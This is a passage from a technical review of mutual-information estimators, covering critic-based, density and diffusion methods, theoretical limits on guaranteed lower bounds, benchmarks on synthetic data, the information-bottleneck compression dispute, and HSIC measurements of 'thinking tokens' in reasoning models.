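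MINE and NWJ have no such ceiling, but their estimates become extremely noisy when mutual information is high. Song and Ermon prove that, even with a perfect critic and n shuffled pairs, the variance of NWJ is at least

(e^I − 1) / n

where I is the true mutual information. For MINE, the same holds in the limit of large n. The trouble comes from the mean over shuffled pairs. Suppose that y is one of 1,024 equally likely values and h identifies it exactly, so that I is ln 1,024. The ratio p(h,y) / (p(h) p(y)) is 1,024 for a pair that matches and 0 for any other. A shuffled pair matches by accident only once in 1,024 times, so the ratio has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1,023, which is exactly e^I − 1. If one draws 100 shuffled pairs, there is a 91% chance that none of them matches. The sample mean is then 0, and MINE's formula asks for the logarithm of 0.

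Bringing this minimum down to a standard deviation of 0.1 nats takes 900 shuffled pairs when I is 2.3 nats and 2.2 million when I is 10 nats. Song and Ermon reduce the variance by clipping the ratio so that a rare match can't dominate the mean, which adds some bias. Poole and colleagues combine NWJ with InfoNCE through a setting α between 0 and 1, which raises the ceiling to ln(K/α) but increases the variance.

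### Density models and diffusion

Another family of estimators models the probabilities themselves. McAllester and Stratos propose training one model to predict y alone and another to predict y from h. The loss of the first approximates H(y), the loss of the second approximates H(y|h), and their difference approximates I(h;y). Each loss is too high on average when measured on new data, so the errors partly cancel, but the difference could be wrong in either direction. If the first loss is too high by more than the second, the estimate is too high. *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (2025) uses a single network for both predictions.

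Normalizing flows are neural networks that one can run backwards, so they relabel their input without losing anything. Because relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged, *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (2024) passes h and y through one flow each and estimates the mutual information of the results. Training shapes the two outputs until a simple model fits them jointly. If the simple model is a Gaussian distribution, the mutual information follows directly from its covariances,

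I = ½ ln [ det Σ₁ · det Σ₂ / det Σ₁₂ ]

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the two outputs and Σ₁₂ is that of both together. A flow can reshape each variable on its own but can't change how the two depend on each other. If that dependence isn't Gaussian, some error remains however good the flows are. As Foresti and colleagues explain, it is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true joint distribution and the simple model. A richer model makes this smaller, but its mutual information is harder to calculate.

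Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to remove noise. Training adds random noise to the data in small steps, and a network learns the "score", which is the direction in which a noisy point would become more probable most quickly. Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi (2023), in *MINDE*, apply this to mutual information. In one version, a network learns to remove noise from h both with y as a hint and without it. If y is informative about h, the hint changes the best direction. Squaring the difference and adding it up over all noise levels gives

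I(h;y) ≈ ∫ ½ g(t)² · mean ‖s(hₜ|y) − s(hₜ)‖² dt

where hₜ is the noisy version of h at time t, s is the score and g(t) sets how quickly noise is added. An error that is the same with and without the hint cancels out. The remaining errors can make the estimate too high or too low. There is also a missing term that vanishes only if the noising goes on forever.

Kholkin, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *InfoBridge*, remove that term by using random paths that lead from h to y, both written as vectors of the same length. The procedure draws a pair, a time t between 0 and 1, and a random point on a path between the pair's two ends. A network then learns to predict the velocity needed to arrive at y on time. It does this once for true pairs and once for shuffled ones, and the mutual information is

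I(h;y) = (1/2ε) ∫ mean ‖v(true) − v(shuffled)‖² dt

where v is the velocity and ε is the amount of randomness in the paths. The formula is exact, so the errors come only from imperfectly learned velocities and from sampling.

Neither diffusion method has a ceiling like ln K, but high mutual information is still hard to estimate. Foresti and colleagues calculate that if the score changes no faster than some fixed rate from one point to the next, the number of samples MINDE needs is proportional to the dimension of h and grows more slowly than the mutual information. But the rate isn't fixed. For two correlated Gaussian variables, it grows roughly as e^(2I), because when y nearly determines h, the possible values of h given y fall in a very narrow range. MINDE also has to start from slightly noisy data, and even a little noise may destroy most of the information in such a narrow range. MINDE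 therefore works best when the information is spread over many dimensions, with only a little in each.

### The limit on every guaranteed lower bound

So many estimators fail at high values that one may suspect a common cause, and McAllester and Stratos found one. Their theorem covers any procedure B that takes N samples and returns a number. Suppose B comes with a guarantee that, for every possible distribution, the true mutual information is at least B with a probability of 99%. Then for N of 50 or more, and again for every distribution,

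B ≤ 2 ln N + 5

with a probability of at least 96%. The guarantee has to be "distribution-free", meaning that it assumes nothing about where the samples come from.

The proof compares two populations that are hard to distinguish from a sample of N. The first has a vast number of possible outcomes. The second keeps the cN² most common of these with their probabilities unchanged, where c is a constant, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another cN² outcomes. The second population has only 2cN² outcomes, so its entropy is at most ln(2cN²), and no variable can share more information with it than that. But a sample of N from either population will rarely contain the same rare outcome twice, so the pattern of repeats looks the same in both. A procedure whose guarantee holds for the second population has to return a low number for it, and must then usually return a low number for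 the first too.

For a label with ten classes, the theorem has no practical effect. I(h;y) is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and the theorem's limit of 2 ln N + 5 is already 12.8 nats with 50 samples. For a text output that shares 100 nats with h, which is only one nat per token in a text of 100 tokens, the theorem rules out any useful guarantee. The guaranteed lower bound can be at most 32.6 nats with a million samples and 46.4 with a billion. Reaching 100 would take about 4 × 10^20 samples.

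| True mutual information | InfoNCE: smallest batch with a high enough ceiling | NWJ: fewest shuffled pairs for a standard deviation of 0.1 nats | Any distribution-free guarantee: fewest samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 nats | 10 | 900 | no limit from the theorem |
| 10 nats | 22,000 | 2.2 million | no limit from the theorem |
| 20 nats | 4.9 × 10^8 | 4.9 × 10^10 | 1,800 |
| 100 nats | 2.7 × 10^43 | 2.7 × 10^45 | 4.3 × 10^20 |

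Meeting these minimum requirements doesn't make an estimate accurate. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) states a stricter version for estimators that compare samples from two distributions, as critics do with true and shuffled pairs. With high probability, a guaranteed lower bound on the divergence between the two distributions is then at most ln N. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original MINE paper, which had claimed that a modest number of samples was enough for an accurate estimate.

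The limit still applies when a researcher can calculate the network's probability of giving any reply in any context but has seen only N contexts. A sample of N contexts with no repeats can't rule out that the population contains only a few times N² different contexts. In that case, I(h;ŷ) would be at most the log of that number, so no guaranteed lower bound can be much higher.

### What escapes the limit

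One way to avoid this limit is to know H(y) in advance. Suppose a researcher trains a model on random strings of 50 digits and wants to know how much of each string is in the activations. Because the researcher chose the digits at random, H(y) is 50 × ln 10, or 115 nats. A probe predicts the digits from h with a total loss of 15 nats per string on new examples. If it always gives every possible digit a probability of at least 1%, the loss on one string can't exceed 230 nats, and the margin of error for 10,000 strings is 3.7 nats at 99% confidence. I(h;y) is therefore at least 115 − 15 − 3.7, or about 96 nats, with 99% confidence. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the guarantee isn't distribution-free and would be false if the strings had come from a short list.

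Another way is to assume something about the structure of the data. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) gives intervals that hold for any sample size and any distribution, provided that both variables have a known, finite number of values. In one example, a binary channel flips one bit in ten, and the true mutual information is 0.531 bits. From 100,000 samples, the paper's simplest method gives an interval from 0.38 to 0.69 bits, and a refined one gives 0.516 to 0.551. For the toy classifier, with four states and two labels, the simplest method gives a margin of about 0.2 bits either way from the same number of photographs. The margin widens quickly as the number of possible combinations of values grows. One could apply the method to real activations by sorting them into a few cells. The lower end of the interval would still be valid for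 the original activations, by the data processing inequality, but the sorting might discard most of the information.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they record from many neurons, since the number of possible firing patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) makes the calculation manageable by assuming that, for a given stimulus, the neurons respond independently. The calculation then requires knowing only how each neuron responds, not how often every combination occurs. The assumption would be hard to defend for artificial networks, because all the activations in a layer come from the same input. Across photographs of cats, for example, many activations will tend to rise and fall together.

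The last option is to give up the guarantee that the estimate stays below the true value. Without it, the difference of two losses and the diffusion estimators can approach 100 nats from a feasible number of samples. This is a serious concession for a gate, since one that relied on the difference of two losses could open simply because the model of y alone was poor. McAllester and Stratos explain why nobody can rule this out for text. A stronger model might find patterns in y that present models miss, which would reduce the estimate of H(y), and proving that no such patterns exist would amount to proving that no far more intelligent predictor is possible.

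Rounding can limit the result even when there are enough samples. Foresti and colleagues consider two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, whose mutual information is I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²). When I is large, a small error in ρ changes I by about e^(2I) times that error. If ρ is one millionth below 1, which is close to the smallest difference that single-precision arithmetic can represent, I is only 6.56 nats. To measure a stronger relationship between two numbers, a computer would have to store them more precisely.

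## Tests of estimators on data whose mutual information is known

The theorems about estimation describe worst cases, so an estimator might still do well on ordinary data. To test this, researchers generate data whose mutual information they can calculate, run the estimator on a sample and compare the estimate with the true value. Values are in nats unless marked as bits.

### Building a test

Most tests start from two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, because their mutual information has a closed formula, I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²). *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) uses ρ = 0.75, which gives 0.41 nats, or 0.60 bits. Combining ten independent pairs of this kind gives two ten-dimensional vectors that share 4.1 nats. Appending columns of unrelated noise to either vector doesn't change the total.

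Gaussian data is an easy test because the correlations capture all the dependence between the variables. A one-to-one transformation of each variable can make the test harder without changing the mutual information. Czyż and colleagues stretch the variables so that extreme values become more common, or roll a line into a spiral in a higher-dimensional space. Their hardest transformation rotates each point around the origin by an angle that grows with the square of its distance from the origin, which turns a straight trend into a swirl.

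Another kind of test uses real images. It starts with two digits whose dependence is known and replaces each with a random handwritten image of that digit. If each digit can be identified from its image without error, the two images have exactly the same mutual information as the two digits. If the digits always match and all ten are equally common, this is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The images are realistic, but the dependence between them is simple because it comes only from the digit labels.

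### Consistency checks and the 2023 benchmark

When the true mutual information is unknown, one can still check whether an estimator's results satisfy known properties of mutual information, as Song and Ermon did with image data. The estimate should be zero for independent variables, and it should not rise when one of the variables is corrupted further. When several unrelated pairs of variables are combined, the estimate for the combination should equal the sum of the estimates for each pair. Failing a check shows that an estimator is wrong, but an inaccurate estimator can still pass all three, for example by always returning zero or half the true value.

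Czyż and colleagues built forty tasks with known answers of up to about 2 nats, and tested nine estimators on 10,000 samples from each. Most of the estimators did well on Gaussian data. When only two pairs of coordinates were related and the rest were noise, the nearest-neighbour method KSG found about 70% of the information with 5 dimensions per variable and 10% with 25, while the neural critics remained stable. All the estimators did poorly on Student distributions, in which the variables can be uncorrelated but tend to take extreme values together. Shortening the tails helped only partly.

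Relabelling also changed the estimates. The critics were accurate up to about 5 nats on Gaussian data but became inaccurate at 2 nats after the swirl transformation. This weakens Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's case for comparing layers by mutual information, since a difference between two estimates could arise because the estimator is less accurate on one layer.

### The 2026 benchmark: no universal winner

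Foresti and colleagues extended this work with two families of tests. The first starts from a known dependence and reshapes each variable, in some cases with a trained normalizing flow. The second starts from real images and links them only by their class or brightness. The benchmark compares two nearest-neighbour methods (KSG and WKL), three critic-based methods (InfoNCE, MINE and NWJ) and two versions of the diffusion method MINDE. MINDE-C removes noise from one variable given the other, and MINDE-J removes it from both together.

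The table gives average estimates over ten runs for correlated Gaussians, the easiest case. Each dimension contributes 2 nats.

| Estimator | 4 dimensions, 100 samples (truth: 8) | 4 dimensions, 100,000 samples (truth: 8) | 64 dimensions, 100,000 samples (truth: 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 3.35 | 7.38 | 4.95 |
| WKL | 8.35 | 8.23 | 60.73 |
| InfoNCE | 5.09 | 5.95 | 6.24 |
| MINE | 6.22 | 6.66 | 9.51 |
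| NWJ | 5.05 | 5.71 | 5.84 |
| MINDE-C | 360.22 | 7.81 | 99.58 |
| MINDE-J | 46.75 | 7.82 | 103.14 |

The critics' estimates barely change with the number of samples, but they level off between 6 and 10 nats. InfoNCE stops at 6.24 nats, its ceiling for a batch of 512. KSG is more misleading because its estimate can fall as the true value rises. It returns 8.93 nats with 8 dimensions, where the true value is 16, and 4.95 nats with 64 dimensions, where the true value is 128. Using it to rank two networks could therefore give the wrong order. WKL looks good with four dimensions, but its estimates with 64 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 24 nats.

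Only the diffusion methods come close to 128 nats, but they overestimate when samples are small. When the true value is 8 nats, MINDE-C returns 360 from 100 samples and 29 from 1,000. A self-modification gate with its threshold Γ set at 20 nats would open on either estimate. A critic-based estimator would have kept the gate shut, but only because such estimators can hardly return a value that high for any network.

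More samples don't always make the diffusion methods accurate. For one 64-dimensional distribution with long tails, MINDE-J's estimates average 288 nats, but the true value is 128. The ten runs differ by only about 2 nats, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Estimates can also depend heavily on the form of the data. MINDE-C's estimate fell from 100 nats to 50 when Foresti and colleagues converted each Gaussian coordinate to a uniform one, which doesn't change the mutual information.

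The estimators rank differently at lower values. With 10,000 samples of correlated Gaussians in at most three dimensions, KSG is off by 0.05 nats when the true value is 2 nats, compared with 0.16 for MINDE-C and 1.22 for MINDE-J. When the true value is 10 nats, KSG is off by 3.8 nats, InfoNCE by 3.9, and the best method, MINDE-J, by 1.9. Bending the data with a normalizing flow makes estimation harder for every method. For a true value of 5 nats, InfoNCE's error grows from 0.3 nats on plain Gaussians to 3.2 nats on data bent into an S-shaped surface.

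Critics do best on the image tests, provided that the images are compressed first. On raw MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, KSG, WKL and InfoNCE didn't finish within the time limit. The true value was 2.3 nats, and the error was 0.40 nats for MINE and 1.36 for NWJ. On raw CIFAR-10 photographs, the critics failed completely. After a trained network had reduced each photograph to 16 numbers, KSG was accurate to within 0.01 nats and the critics to within 0.03. With 512 numbers per photograph, the critics' errors were at most 0.05 nats, KSG was too slow, and both versions of MINDE, which use diffusion models, broke down numerically. A diffusion model has to learn the whole distribution of each variable, including the parts unrelated to the other variable.

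### Sensitivity to a little noise

Some failures come from mutual information itself rather than the estimator, because it can be very sensitive to small amounts of noise. Foresti and colleagues take two Gaussian variables whose correlation is one billionth below 1, so that they share 10 nats. If each variable has a standard deviation of 1, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to both would make no visible difference on a graph, but it would lower the correlation to about 0.9999 and the mutual information to 4.3 nats.

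MINDE uses only data with some noise added, so it effectively estimates the mutual information of the noisy data, which is lower than that of the clean data. Starting at a lower noise level would reduce this underestimate but require more samples.

### Reliable estimates from 256 samples

A good estimate is sometimes possible even with high-dimensional data. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, argue that the difficulty is determined by the latent dimension, which is the number of dimensions in which two variables depend on each other. Their main test starts from ten pairs of correlated Gaussians that share 4 bits in total. Two fixed networks with random weights then map each set of ten numbers non-linearly to 500. From only 256 samples, their procedure returns 4.1 ± 0.2 bits.

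The result depends on the ten hidden dimensions. Abdelaleem and colleagues kept the total at 4 bits but spread it over 100 pairs, and the estimator recovered only part of it even from about 100,000 samples. With 500 pairs, the estimate stayed far below 4 bits. Each pair is then so weakly correlated that it is hard to tell from chance. For K equally strong Gaussian pairs with correlation ρ, the number of samples needed to detect any dependence at all is about

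N = K (1 − ρ)² / 2ρ²

When the total is 4 bits, 100 pairs give a ρ of 0.23 and an N of about 550, while 500 pairs give a ρ of 0.11 and an N of about 18,000. For weak correlations, N grows roughly as the square of K. An accurate estimate takes more samples than this, and the formula doesn't count the samples needed to learn to undo the scrambling.

### Flagging a bad estimate

The procedure also tries to detect its own failures:

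1. Train a critic that compresses each variable to a few numbers and scores a pair by the dot product of the results. Stop when the estimate on held-out data peaks, but report the estimate on the training data at that point.
2. Divide the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10, and average the estimates from the parts.
3. Let the critic use more numbers per variable, and repeat until the estimate stops rising.
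4. Plot the estimate against γ and fit a quadratic curve, a₂γ² + a₁γ + a₀. If |a₂/a₁| is above 0.1, drop the largest γ and fit again. If only values up to 5 are left, report that the estimate is unreliable.
5. Otherwise, fit a straight line and extend it to γ = 0, which stands for infinite data.

The last two steps work because γ is inversely proportional to the sample size. If the bias shrinks in proportion to γ as data is added, the points form a straight line that can be extended. A curve means that the bias isn't yet shrinking in this way.

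Step 1 departs from the usual practice of reporting results on held-out data. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the held-out value tends to be too low, and report that their procedure never significantly overestimated the mutual information in their tests. Their argument assumes that the trained critic is close to the best possible one. Without that assumption, the reported number isn't a lower bound on the mutual information, even on average.

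The straight-line check can pass wrong estimates and flag correct ones. On one of the forty tasks from *Beyond Normal*, in which the swirl transformation acts on three-dimensional variables, the true value is 1.02 nats. The procedure returned 0.69 ± 0.04, and the points were straight enough to pass. On another task, the procedure's estimate of 1.02 ± 0.07 matched the true value, but the check marked it as unreliable. A critic with layers of 256 units instead of 16 corrected the first error, returning 0.99 ± 0.05. The check is meant to detect bias that more data would remove, so it can miss the error when a critic is too simple to represent the dependence and its estimates converge to the wrong value.

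The error bars can also miss the true value. With 16,384 samples of the 500-dimensional data, the procedure returned 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, when the true value was 4. This estimate was worse than the one from the smaller sample, yet its interval was narrower. When Abdelaleem and colleagues applied their check to a different estimator, GAN-DIME, with 256 samples, the check accepted an estimate of 1.14 ± 0.15 bits. They noticed that the fitted line ran above the points at large γ, and added a check for that pattern.

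### Compressing before estimating

*Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (Gowri, Lun and colleagues, 2024) relies on the same condition but separates compression from estimation. Neural networks first compress each variable to eight numbers, and KSG then estimates the mutual information between the compressed versions. By the data processing inequality, the compressed versions cannot share more information than the originals.

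If two variables have thousands of unrelated coordinates and share only one, a network that compresses each variable on its own will probably lose the shared coordinate. Gowri and colleagues therefore train the network to reconstruct both variables from each set of eight numbers. They train on half of the data and estimate mutual information on the other half, so that coincidences memorised in training don't inflate the estimate.

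With 2,000 samples of Gaussian data, the method gave stable estimates for up to 5,000 dimensions, while KSG, MINE and InfoNCE almost completely failed above 100 dimensions. These tests involved at most 2 bits of mutual information and nine related pairs of coordinates, and accuracy fell as the number of related pairs grew. When every coordinate was related to its partner, compression had no advantage.

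Abdelaleem and colleagues report that the method estimated 0.65 bits from 256 samples and 1.6 bits from 16,384 on the scrambled 500-dimensional data, whose true mutual information is 4 bits. They attribute the low estimates to the method compressing the two variables independently, but they overlook that it trains each compressed variable to predict the other. A simpler explanation may be that the method's default of eight numbers per variable is too few for a ten-dimensional dependence. MINDE did much worse on the same data, estimating 131 and 412 bits from 16,384 samples.

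### Do language-model activations meet the condition?

Correlation between the thousands of activations in a layer helps if it confines h to a few directions. But the condition concerns the dependence between h and the other variable, so whether it holds depends on the choice of "output".

For a true answer y with few possible values, the condition always holds in principle. All the information h carries about y is in the probabilities p(y|h), which amount to k − 1 free numbers for k possible answers, so a yes-or-no question needs only one number, however wide the layer is. The hard part is finding the function that computes these numbers from h. For example, an encrypted document and its topic have a low-dimensional dependence, but no practical critic would find it. The scrambling networks in the 500-dimensional test have one hidden layer each, whereas a large language model has dozens of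 layers, so success on that test doesn't show that a critic could recover the information in a language model's activations.

The condition is much less likely to hold between h and a long text, or between two layers. If two layers of 4,096 dimensions shared just 10 bits, spread evenly over all their dimensions, detecting any dependence would take about 540,000 samples by the formula above. If different texts nearly always give different activations, as Nikolaou and colleagues found, the layers share far more than 10 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested their method only up to about 10 bits, and Gowri and colleagues warn that theirs fails when one variable almost determines the other.

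The closest evidence comes from a language model for proteins, ProtTrans5, which represents each protein as 1,024 numbers. Gowri and colleagues took proteins from a bacterium and a plant, and paired them so that they shared a known amount of information between 0 and 1 bit. The estimates from Gowri and colleagues' own method were consistently close to the true value, while KSG's were too low and the critics' were nearly always zero. This shows that a good estimator can be accurate on a thousand correlated activations, but not that natural dependences are low-dimensional, because the pairing depended on a single two-valued label.

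Gowri and colleagues also used the same model for a test on natural pairs. They estimated 2.8 bits of mutual information between proteins that bind to each other as ligand and receptor, and about zero after shuffling the pairs. The shuffled result makes a false positive unlikely, but the true value is unknown, so the 2.8 bits could be far too low.

A researcher could test the condition on a text model by letting the critic use more and more numbers per variable. If the estimate stopped rising at 20 numbers, that would suggest a latent dimension of about 20. But the estimate could miss weak dependences spread over hundreds of dimensions, which are undetectable below a certain sample size. To support the conclusion, the plateau would have to stay in the same place as the sample grew.

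A more direct test would build a known amount of mutual information into the activations by pairing texts by a label such as topic. One could then feed the texts to the model and check whether the estimator recovers the information that the labels share. Adding independent labels one at a time, such as language, tense or author, would raise the latent dimension until the estimates became inaccurate. This would show how many dimensions the estimator can handle in that model's activations, but not how many the dependence of interest has.

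## Measurements inside trained networks

The true mutual information in a trained network is unknown, so estimates can't be checked against it. Researchers began with classifiers so small that they could run every possible input through them. Their results started a long dispute about whether networks learn by discarding information, and much of the disagreement arose from differences in how each group rounded the activations. Later studies of language models use substitutes for either mutual information or the activations.

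### Fitting and compression in a small classifier

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Each input was one of 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 binary values, one value for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere. A fixed rule gave each pattern one of two labels, with a little randomness, so that the input x carried 0.99 bits of information about the label y. The final layer used a sigmoid, and all other neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1.

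To measure a layer, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded the bin of every neuron's activation for all 4,096 patterns. This gives the binned layer's probabilities without sampling error. They plotted I(x;h) against I(h;y) for each layer during training, in a diagram called the information plane. Fifty networks with different random starting weights followed similar paths. In the "fitting" phase, which lasted the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), I(h;y) rose quickly. In the "compression" phase, over the following thousands of epochs, I(x;h) slowly fell.

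Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that compression was largely why deep networks don't overfit. Training adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples, and after about 350 epochs the random differences between batches outweighed the average adjustment. From then on, they argued, the weights wander almost at random while the training error stays low, which erases details of the input that the task doesn't need. However, in their networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, compression also reduced I(h;y), an effect they compared to overfitting.

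### A bin width acts as noise

In these networks, the mutual information between x and the binned activations fell. The true I(x;h) could not have fallen, because a one-to-one tanh layer keeps it at H(x), which is 12 bits for 4,096 patterns.

Each of the 30 bins is 0.067 wide, so activations of 0.41 and 0.46 fall into the same bin and count as equal, as if noise of about one bin width had blurred the neuron's output. The network itself adds no such noise, so the next layer receives the exact value and its own activations differ accordingly.

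*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019; updated from a 2018 conference paper) shows the effect in a network with a single hidden neuron. The input x is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and h = tanh(wx), where w is the weight. Because x determines the bin, the mutual information between x and the binned activation equals the entropy of the binned activation. With 30 bins, the values are as follows.

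| Weight w | Where the activations fall | I(x; binned h) | True I(x;h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | a few bins around zero | 2.6 bits | infinite |
| 1 | almost evenly across all 30 bins | 4.9 bits | infinite |
| 100 | nearly all in the two outermost bins | 1.2 bits | infinite |

Networks usually start with small weights, which grow during training. The binned value for a tanh neuron therefore rises and then falls, even though the neuron never loses any information. A ReLU neuron is flat on only one side. Half the inputs give zero, while the outputs for the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows, so the binned value keeps rising.

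Saxe and colleagues found the same contrast in full networks. They reproduced the compression phase with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU. Because ReLU activations have no upper limit, they used 100 bins between the smallest and largest activations during training. I(x;h) rose throughout training, with no sign of compression. They repeated the comparison on larger networks that classify handwritten digits, using an estimator that assumes Gaussian noise instead of binning the activations. The tanh network compressed, while the ReLU network did so only in its final layer, which used sigmoid neurons.

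Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposal that random wandering of the weights causes compression. They trained tanh networks on all the examples at once, which removes the random differences between batches, and the networks compressed about as much as before. Random wandering is therefore not the main explanation. They also found no evident causal link between compression and performance on new examples, since networks could compress without generalising well, or generalise without compressing.

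Adding noise to hidden layers also makes networks hard to compare. Saxe and colleagues describe linear networks that compute exactly the same outputs but have different mutual information once noise is added. For example, doubling the weights into a layer and halving the weights out of it leaves the outputs unchanged. But noise of a fixed size now obscures less of the layer's activity, so the measured information rises.

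Part of the compression idea still held. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about them during training, even though total information about the input could rise. This compression happened during fitting, not in a later phase.

### Real noise and clusters of activations

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made the noise part of the network. They used the same architecture and data as Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby but added independent Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.005, to the output of every hidden neuron. This makes I(x;h) finite, and the next layer receives the same noisy values that the researcher measures. A separate network for handwritten digits made about 50 errors on its validation images with no noise, about 50 with a noise level of 0.05, and 2,200 with a level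 of 0.5.

Knowing the noise distribution makes estimation easier, because a layer's activations follow a mixture of Gaussians, each centred on a noise-free activation. Guaranteeing an error of about 0.8 nats would still have required 4 billion samples under the paper's theorem. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that more samples did not change the results.

The tanh network still compressed, and a smaller example shows why. A single noisy tanh neuron has to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1, which form one class, from the input 3, which forms the other. With a weight of zero, all four inputs give the same output, so the mutual information is 0. As the weight grows, the outputs separate, and four equally likely outputs that are fully distinguishable would carry 2 bits. With further growth, the three outputs of the first class crowd together near −1 until the noise hides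 the differences between them. When two of them have merged, 1.5 bits remain. When all three have merged, 0.81 bits remain, and the output reveals only the input's class.

With more noise, the three outputs are indistinguishable from the start, so the mutual information only rises as the two classes move apart. The same training run therefore has a compression phase at the lower noise level but not at the higher one.

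In the full network, I(x;h) rose while the activations spread out and fell when inputs of the same class formed tight clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier binned measurements had tracked this clustering. Spread-out activations occupy many bins, so the entropy of the bins is high, and it falls as the activations cluster. The 2017 curves therefore showed a real change in how the activations were arranged, but not a change in mutual information.

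Goldfeld and colleagues disagree with Saxe and colleagues about how much compression depends on the activation function. The Goldfeld group's noisy network compressed even with linear neurons, and so did a small example they built with a "leaky" ReLU, which has no flat side. Clustering can therefore happen without tanh, although their ordinary ReLU network hardly compressed.

The two groups agree that compression and generalisation have no simple relationship. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights of the tanh network so that few neurons reached the flat parts of the curve, compression disappeared but test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the unconstrained network. In the unconstrained network, test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two layers were compressing.

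Binning also stops being informative in larger networks. In the deterministic version of the digit classifier, Goldfeld and colleagues gave each neuron only two bins, but almost every one of 10,000 images still fell into its own cell. The binned value was therefore about ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, at every layer and throughout training. Clustering did occur in this network, but it was visible only in single neurons and in the distances between activation vectors. The problem would probably be worse in large language models, whose layers have far more neurons.

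### Where the dispute stands

The mathematical part of the dispute is settled. In a deterministic network with tanh or sigmoid neurons, any rise and fall in the I(x;h) curve must come from rounding, noise or estimation error.

Researchers can avoid choosing bins by studying networks that round their activations. *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2022) analyses such "quantized" networks, where one can compute the mutual information exactly. The rounding is part of the network's computation, so the next layer never receives differences smaller than one step. But the result still depends on the step size, which engineers normally choose for speed and memory.

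Researchers still don't know whether clustering helps networks generalise, a question Goldfeld and colleagues left for future work. Schwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), includes a version of the 2017 paper that still presents the two phases as a finding. *Learning is Forgetting* still builds on the broader idea that learning involves discarding information, but the correlation it reports across language models does not show that discarding information causes better performance. As of 2026, a fall in I(x;h) is not good evidence that a network has learned to generalise.

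### Peaks at "Wait" and "Hmm"

The best-known recent measurements concern the true answer, y, rather than the input. Qian and colleagues studied six reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Five were from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the sixth was QwQ-32B. They gave the models 100 competition problems from the MATH dataset. At each token a model wrote, they compared the last layer's vector, hₜ, with the vector the same model produces when it reads the correct answer.

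Most tokens had low and fairly stable values, but a few had sudden peaks. Qian and colleagues counted a value as a peak if it exceeded the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, a common rule for outliers. Peaks made up between 0.5% and 4.8% of the tokens, depending on the model. They then used the model's output matrix to turn the vectors at the peaks into words. The most frequent words included "So", "Let", "Hmm" and "Wait", which they called thinking tokens.

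The values are not mutual information but the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which needs n pairs of vectors and works as follows:

1. Calculate how similar each hidden vector is to every other, using exp(−distance² / 2σ²). The result is 1 for identical vectors and near 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth, σ, sets what counts as distant.
2. Do the same for the answer vectors. This gives two tables of similarities, K and L.
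3. Shift the entries of each table so that every row and column averages zero, multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products and divide by (n − 1)².

In matrix form,

HSIC = tr(K C L C) / (n − 1)²

where C is the matrix that does the centring and tr is the sum of the diagonal. The result is high if questions with similar hidden vectors also have similar answer vectors. Suppose that four questions produce two well-separated pairs of hidden vectors. If the answer vectors form the same two pairs, HSIC is about 0.44, and if they form pairs that cut across the first two, it is about 0. The mutual information between the two groupings would be 1 bit and 0 bits.

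These values assume a suitable σ. If σ is much smaller than the distances within each pair, every vector is similar only to itself, and HSIC is 0.33 for both arrangements. If σ is much larger than the distance between the pairs, all the vectors look alike, and HSIC is 0 for both. The bandwidth σ therefore matters in much the same way as the bin width in the earlier dispute. Rescaling the activations also changes HSIC unless σ changes too, whereas mutual information stays the same, which made it attractive for comparing networks.

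Qian and colleagues chose σ by searching between 50 and 400. Their average values range from 0.06 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 4.04 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. This 67-fold difference is more likely to reflect the scale of the vectors than how much information the two models' representations contain about the answers. The formula printed in the paper also can't produce the higher figure, because its value can't exceed 1. After centring, each table's diagonal sums to at most n − 1, and the trace of the product can't exceed the product of these sums. The reported values must therefore involve some other formula or scaling.

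Every reasoning model had a higher average than the ordinary language model it was trained from. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the average was 1.31 before reasoning training and 3.35 after. Qian and colleagues conclude that reasoning training adds information about the answer, but training that only changed the scale of the activations could also raise the average. The values are best read as a ranking of the tokens within one response.

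### A bound that an always-wrong model violates

Qian and colleagues support their interpretation with two theorems about the probability of error, pₑ. The upper bound is

pₑ ≤ ½ [ H(y) − I(y; h₁, …, h_T) ]

where h₁ to h_T are the hidden vectors of the whole response and the information is in bits. More information about the answer would thus seem to guarantee fewer errors.

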